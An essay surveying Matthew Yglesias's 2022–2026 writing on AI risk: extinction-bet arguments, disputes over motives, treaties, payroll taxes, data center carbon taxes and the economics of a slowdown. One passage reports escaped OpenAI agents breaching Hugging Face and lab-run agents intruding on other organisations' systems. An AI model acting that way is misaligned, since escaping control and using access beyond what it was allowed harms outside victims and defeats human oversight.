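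A hypothetical example shows the argument's appeal. Two investors each have $10,000 to put away for ten years, and both are certain that AI will take off. If people survive, an AI fund turns the money into $30,000 and government bonds turn it into $12,000. If everyone dies, both investments are worthless. The investor who puts extinction at 5 percent expects 0.95 × $30,000 = $28,500 from the fund, while the one who puts it at 85 percent expects $4,500. But the risk of extinction lowers the expected value of the fund and the bonds by the same proportion, so both investors expect the fund to be worth two and a half times as much as the bonds.

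Now suppose both investors think there is a 10 percent chance that AI is a bubble. If it is, nobody dies, the fund falls to $2,000, and the bonds still pay $12,000.

| Chance of a bubble | Chance of extinction | Expected value of AI fund | Expected value of bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $28,500 | $11,400 |
| None | 85% | $4,500 | $1,800 |
| 10% | 5% | $25,700 | $11,400 |
| 10% | 85% | $1,700 | $1,800 |

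In the last row, the bonds are the better investment. The more pessimistic investor has a 15 percent chance of surviving to be paid, and two-thirds of that chance comes from scenarios in which AI fails to take off. Yglesias's argument therefore works only if the risk of extinction is modest or AI is almost certain to take off.

It also leaves out the choice between saving and spending, where 5 percent and 85 percent lead to very different behaviour. In Bet On It's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), the economist Bryan Caplan reports paying Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. If the chance of extinction by then is 5 percent, the expected repayment is $475, which makes the bet a terrible loan for Colburn, but at 85 percent it is $75, which makes it a bargain. The borrower has to stay able to repay, though,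 which limits how freely he can spend the money.

Whether Cowen's puts are worth buying depends on whether someone expects a warning before catastrophe. If $500 buys a put that pays $20,000 in a crash, it is worth buying whenever the chance of a crash is above 2.5 percent. People who expect visible disasters first should therefore buy it whether they put the chance of extinction at 5 percent or 85, while people who expect a sudden end with no warning should not buy it at either number. Cowen thinks many bad scenarios, perhaps most, would bring a warning, but many of the people he argued with in Berkeley expected none. Safetyists who agree with Cowen on this point could easily hold both puts and AI stocks, as he suggests, and for them Yglesias hasn't really answered the challenge.

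But Cowen's remark about easy bets doesn't apply to the index calls, which expire worthless unless the market rises sharply. Safetyists who buy them are risking money on the first half of their thesis. The ordinary AI trade can also lose money. Cowen mentions that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026, though he didn't find this especially worrying.

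Cowen doesn't seem to have replied to Yglesias directly. He had already ended his August follow-up by guessing that worried people cling to their most dramatic fear because it holds their group together.

### Arguments about motive

Four days after answering Cowen, Yglesias discussed this kind of suspicion. Some people on the left think talk of extinction distracts from duller problems such as jobs and algorithmic discrimination. Many ordinary people assume that AI executives who warn about their own products are advertising them, or want regulatory capture (rules that protect big companies from competitors). Opponents of regulation say that the people who have worried longest are weirdos or got the idea from science fiction.

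Yglesias concedes that superintelligence seemed so far-fetched ten years ago, or even two, that devoting a career to it was eccentric by definition. "So, yes, these are eccentric people," he says. "So what?" He adds that the founders of successful long-shot companies tend to be odd for the same reason. His logic is sound, because the first people to take up an unpopular idea will usually be unusual whether or not the idea is true. The comparison with founders is weaker, because it includes only the odd people whose companies succeeded and leaves out the many who lost their money.

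Other writers have dealt with the charge of hype more thoroughly. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at at least 10 percent. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes Coxon's statement that executives tone down their fears for the press, as well as the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

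This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and isn't limited to people with shares to sell. But sincere people can still write rules that suit their employers. Duncan worries that a handful of companies will use the fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. An expensive licensing system would shut out small competitors whatever the motives behind it.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own interests have been amplifying the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign. Johnston grants that well-funded groups are also working hard to publicise the risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks the extinction scenario is absurd but defends Coxon against people, apparently on the right, who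 cast him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus disputes the claim without attacking the person making it, as Yglesias asks sceptics to do.

The complaint about distraction is harder to dismiss, because the harms are real. Grossman blames the American military's over-reliance on AI targeting for the bombing of an Iranian school that killed more than 100 children. He also cites an allegation that the insurer UnitedHealth used an error-prone model to deny claims, and cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide. He thinks these problems often come from people overrating AI, and that governments already have proven ways to handle disruptive technology. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) adds that people who blindly believe the warnings of doom may miss the risk that AI destabilises the economy or society.

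None of this shows that extinction is unlikely, and a government can regulate insurers and superintelligence at the same time. But attention is limited, and someone who puts the risk of extinction near zero will reasonably resent every hearing about it. That disagreement depends on how likely extinction is, which is the question Yglesias wanted to debate from the start.

Critics can also fairly ask about the people who are worried about AI. Newport blames the "eccentric way" a few companies pursue AI, a complaint about their methods as much as their character. Duncan titles one section of his essay "A reference check is not an ad hominem". The reference check shouldn't matter much to an engineer who can judge the technical arguments directly, but Yglesias can't, so he relies on the good judgement of people he trusts. If their good judgement is a reason to believe them, evidence of bad judgement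 has to count too.

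## What he wants politicians and AI companies to do

In 2022 Yglesias had no law to recommend. The only one he considered in his Slow Boring post on the *Terminator* films was a ban on AI research, which he rejected because it "just means passing the baton to China." Since then he has written about payroll taxes, electricity bills and driverless cars, and in September 2026 he wrote about how to stop AI companies from rushing into recursive self-improvement.

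### A ban or a treaty

Yglesias's case against a ban begins with military competition. The American, Russian and Chinese armed forces are secretive, somewhat paranoid and afraid of losing ground to one another, so he called an American ban unilateral disarmament. In William Gibson's Sprawl novels, the Turing Police enforce a rule against building AGI, and Yglesias asked how anyone would set up such a force in a world of rival states. He wanted "a positive research program" on safe superintelligence instead. In his script for a party conversation, the safety researcher adds that safe systems should be able to "preempt dangerous misaligned ones."

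That addition creates a difficulty, because a safe system can stop an unsafe one only if it is built earlier or is stronger. Safety research by itself therefore doesn't end the race, since the safe system's builders still have to stay ahead of their rivals and may cut corners to do it.

The argument also works only against a ban by one country, since an agreement that bound China too wouldn't give China the lead. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, pointed out that the usual reasoning about races would rule out all arms control treaties, yet governments have signed treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The commenter also thought that China was content to copy American advances, though a blog comment is poor evidence of Chinese intentions.

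In September 2026 one of Yglesias's subscribers told him that an international agreement was the only way to avoid a race between companies and nations. He answered the economic half of the question and set aside the half about governance. He has said more about climate treaties. In August 2026 he recalled on Columbia Energy Exchange, a Columbia University podcast, that he and many other journalists had written in 2008 and 2009 about the importance of a binding global agreement. The agreement didn't work out, and he thinks Western campaigners have "underreacted" to that. He would vote for a worldwide carbon price in a referendum but expects it would lose.

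An AI treaty might have better prospects than a climate treaty. Only a few countries have companies near the frontier, and an AI that escaped control would threaten the country that built it, whereas much of the harm from American emissions falls on people in the tropics. But an AI treaty would be harder to verify than an arms treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but a building full of chips used to train the next model could look identical to one used to answer customers' questions. So the 2022 post gives a good reason for the United States not to stop alone, but leaves open whether it should try to get every country to stop.

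### Planning for an ordinary upheaval

Yglesias used to dismiss fears about automation. In a 2015 Vox feature, "The Automation Myth", he argued that weak demand was holding back employment and that productivity was growing too slowly. In *It's time to take AI job loss seriously*, Yglesias (2025) says events proved him right about that period, but that the worry deserves serious thought this time.

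He followed this up on May 28, 2025 with *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* in Slow Boring, which says AI could overshadow many of today's political issues by 2028. He describes three possible futures: AI progress slows sharply or fails to pan out, it accelerates into a singularity or global doom, or AI brings a "normal" economic transformation with many benefits and many costs. Most of the post is about the third, because he thinks good policy makes a huge difference there.

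He mainly criticizes Vice President JD Vance. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance how people would respond to a sense of their own obsolescence, Vance said that people in the 1970s predicted cash machines would put hundreds of thousands of bank tellers out of work, but that there are more tellers now than when the machines appeared. Yglesias replies that the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. He takes this to show that the timing of such changes is hard to predict, more than that the forecasts were completely wrong. Online banking probably eliminated more of these jobs than cash machines did, which weakens Vance's example further, because a job can survive one technology and then be eliminated by the next.

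Vance also imagined truck drivers getting more sleep and concentrating on the last mile of a delivery. But driverless taxis already handle city streets, and the savings from a driverless truck come from not employing a driver. Yglesias adds that Vance would never accept higher productivity as a defence of moving car-parts factories to Mexico, which also raised productivity and took away some towns' whole purpose. But he credits Vance for engaging with the subject, which Trump and most Democrats weren't doing.

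The post is strongest on payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and part of Medicare, the public pension and health programmes for older Americans. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which $60 is wages, and a 12 percent payroll tax raises $7.20. If AI lifts output to $150 while wages slip to $50, the tax raises only $6, even though output has grown by half. The programmes would run short of money just when the country could most easily afford them, which Yglesias calls "a dumb, avoidable problem."

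His remedies answer particular problems of this kind:

- **Congestion pricing.** If people can relax while the car drives, they'll take more long trips and traffic will get worse, so cities should charge for busy roads. They should also change their parking rules to free the space that driverless cars could save.
- **Pollution taxes.** AI raises the demand for electricity. The government should tax the resulting pollution and lighten taxes on activities it wants to encourage.
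- **Housing reform.** AI is likely to automate office work before building work. When most of an economy becomes more productive, wages rise and labour-intensive work gets dearer, so housing could become scarce while digital entertainment becomes almost free. Cities can at least remove the rules that limit building.

Yglesias then admits that he has "pulled a bit of a trick", because he already favoured these policies ten or fifteen years earlier. He says they aren't good enough or creative enough. He leaves open the hardest question, how to tax an economy in which human labour has lost much of its value. A pollution tax is unlikely to replace the lost revenue, because it raises less as companies cut their pollution.

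Congestion pricing and more housing would be worth having even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, so they avoid the problem that gave Yglesias writer's block nine months later. But they don't address the risk of an AI escaping human control.

### Data centers and the voters

His most specific AI policy proposals concern data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. In *Avoiding a data center electricity price apocalypse*, Yglesias (2025) worries that rich AI companies could outbid everyone else for the existing power supply, and that the typical person would then experience the AI revolution as a higher cost of living. But these companies care more about speed than price, so regulators could make them pay for new infrastructure that other customers would also use.

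On Columbia Energy Exchange, Yglesias described a possible bargain in which the government lets AI companies build faster and they pay for something the public needs. American utilities usually recover such costs through everyone's bills, which he says hits poorer people harder than a general sales tax would. He is wary of simply blocking data centers or capping rates. Both might keep prices down for a while, but he fears they would backfire on progressives, who also want electric cars and heating and will need a much bigger grid to power them.

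By early August 2026, Yglesias was suggesting a carbon tax on data centers. Slow Boring's *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?* proposes setting it at the global social cost of carbon, with penalties for American companies that move their computing to untaxed data centers abroad. He thinks most complaints about data centers, including those about water, are overblown, but that their emissions do real harm. To explain why he would still build them, he imagines a National Cancer Shield that prevents every cancer in America as long as it gets 100 terawatt hours of electricity. He argues that anyone sensible would build the power stations and accept some extra warming. AI hasn't cured cancer, but he thinks the same reasoning applies on a smaller scale if AI is useful.

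He also considers who gets the benefits. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the leading AI companies, which would share the profits among Americans. People in Nigeria and Bangladesh would receive no shares, even though they would face more dangerous heat.

Yglesias argues that although voters hate carbon taxes, they also hate data centers, so they might welcome a carbon tax on data centers. He has wanted pollution taxes for years, so he could be committing what he calls the "pundit's fallacy", the assumption that the policies a pundit prefers are also good politics. People who don't want a data center nearby may still object if it pays the tax. And because the tax is on emissions, a company that ran recursive self-improvement on nuclear power would pay almost nothing.

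How much voters care about AI is in dispute. AI executives had told Yglesias privately that they expected anti-AI populism to be a major issue in the 2028 election. In *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real* (February 26, 2026), Yglesias was "pretty skeptical" of this and attributed opposition to data centers to their local effects. Polls since then partly support him. In Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (August 2026), Smith cites a Gallup survey in which opponents of data centers gave reasons that included water, energy use and higher bills. But he also cites a Marquette poll in which voters called AI bad for society by 65 percent to 35. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, found that in five national polls, 55 to 77 percent of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

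So the hostility extends well beyond people who live near data centers, although those who express it in a poll won't necessarily vote on the issue. Two states have already paused data center construction, New York in July 2026 and Texas in August.

They did so with very little information. In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) describes abandoning an article because he couldn't find out how many data centers the country had built in 2025. Charts from the Pew Research Center and the Manhattan Institute disagreed, partly because one counted buildings and the other counted gigawatts. Someone who arranges data center deals for a large technology company told him that firms treat some of the figures as trade secrets. A government that can't count its own data centers would also struggle to prove to China that it was limiting them under any treaty.

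Yglesias gives his clearest advice on campaigning about AI indirectly, by criticizing the Trump administration. In his September 10 mailbag, he called it "politically bizarre" for the administration to present itself as the industry's greatest friend without reassuring people about electricity prices.

### Coxon's resignation and the September plan

In the summer of 2026, the escaped OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published its official report in late August. The breach was one of several cases that year in which agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. The Hugging Face attack gave people who had warned about AI escaping control a small example, with victims who had never agreed to take part in a test.

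Then Coxon resigned from Anthropic. His announcement on X drew 159 million views, according to Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he complained of unsafe practices and a tendency to underestimate what AI can do. He also gave up his Anthropic shares, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

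On September 14, in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias tried to explain to people who had been giving the same warning for years why Coxon's worked. He argued that nearly everyone outside the field assumes people who thought AI was dangerous wouldn't build it. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all said many times that AI could be very risky but kept building it, so the public took their warnings for marketing or politics. Coxon, however, acted the way ordinary people expect a frightened person to act.

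This is persuasive, especially given the shares, because few people would give up a stake in Anthropic to help with its publicity. But resignation alone can't explain the reaction, since other researchers had left AI companies over safety with much less effect. Yglesias acknowledges that the Hugging Face breach and other security incidents had prepared people to listen.

He then explains why most of Coxon's worried colleagues haven't left, which puzzles outsiders. He starts in 2015, when Google dominated AI but ran it as a quasi-academic side project. Altman, Musk and others feared that a self-interested company would end up owning a dangerous technology, so they founded OpenAI as a nonprofit to work on it themselves. (Many of them also thought the technology should be open, but safety-minded people now mostly prefer private testing before release.) On this view, if everyone who is worried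 quits, only people who aren't worried will be left in charge.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company although he said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic has no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

But the same history can also support an argument against staying. OpenAI was meant to be a check on Google, and it became a competitor. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic, partly over safety, and it became a competitor to OpenAI. Each decision was defensible, but together they created the pressure to race that Coxon complains about. The argument for staying is also much stronger for some jobs than for others. Hubinger's team studies how to make models safe, while pretraining makes them more capable, so someone who is worried about AI and does pretraining well may be speeding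 up what they fear.

Yglesias doesn't claim to know that a mass resignation would be a good idea. In the post, he also promises advice for AI professionals with safety concerns and the right "order of operations" for preventing a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement. Public discussion of the post seems to have left out the details of both, and inferring them from his other writing would be guesswork. The aim of preventing such a sprint goes further than his position in 2022, when he wanted research that would make superintelligence safe. He now also wants to control how fast companies develop it.

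*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that chief executives of leading AI companies similarly called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's post. Trump refused, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins."

### Whether slowing down would wreck the economy

The subscriber who proposed an international agreement also worried that a slowdown would burst the AI bubble and bring down the economy. Yglesias thinks this worry rests on a mistake. People notice that data center construction accounts for a large share of recent growth, subtract it, and conclude that growth would otherwise have been dismal. They overlook that the workers, capital and electricity now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere.

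To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose an economy produced $1,000 last year and $1,020 this year, or 2 percent growth. Data center construction rose from $15 to $30, accounting for three-quarters of that growth. Now suppose data center construction had stayed at $15, or had stopped completely, and the resources that moved to other work were 80 percent as productive there.

| Workers, capital and power that find other uses | Growth if construction stays at $15 | Growth if construction stops |
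|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | −1.0% |
| One third | 0.9% | −0.2% |
| All | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The top row shows the subtraction Yglesias objects to. The bottom row is closer to his view, and in it even a complete stop lowers growth by only 0.6 percentage points. He made a related point about green jobs programmes on Columbia Energy Exchange, saying that when unemployment is low, anyone who promises to create jobs should ask "what jobs are they quitting?" An electrician who isn't wiring a data center, for example, can work on an apartment building.

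But the economy doesn't get to the bottom row at once, because a half-finished data center can't become apartments, even if its electricians can change employers in a week. His own account of the last two decades shows how long the transition can last. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with jobs fell to just below 75 percent in the winter of 2009–10 and had recovered only to 77.1 percent four years later. He blames policymakers who feared inflation and did too little to revive spending. After Covid, policymakers made different choices, and the share was back to 80.9 percent by June 2023. People and machines sat idle for years in the earlier recovery, so his claim about a slowdown depends on the Federal Reserve and Congress responding quickly. They might have room to do so, since less competition for electricians and power would ease the pressure on prices.

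Falling share prices would make their job harder. Smith warns that widespread bans on data centers would cut off the main source of American growth, put many people out of work and shrink their retirement savings. After a stock market crash, people feel poorer and spend less, even though physical assets such as power stations are intact. Businesses would then hire less just when displaced workers need jobs. Smith objects to the timing of the bans, but in the long run he favours limits on the resources that go to AI. He fears that AI's owners could otherwise bid up the price of energy until ordinary people can't afford fuel or food.

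A slowdown aimed at recursive self-improvement also wouldn't have to stop construction. Companies could pause work on more powerful models and keep building data centers to serve their existing customers, which would put the economy closer to the table's middle column than its right-hand one. Their shares might still fall sharply, because investors bought them expecting more powerful models. If those models would have been as useful as Yglesias expects, the table understates the economic loss from delaying them, because it includes the construction work but not what the finished data centers would have done.
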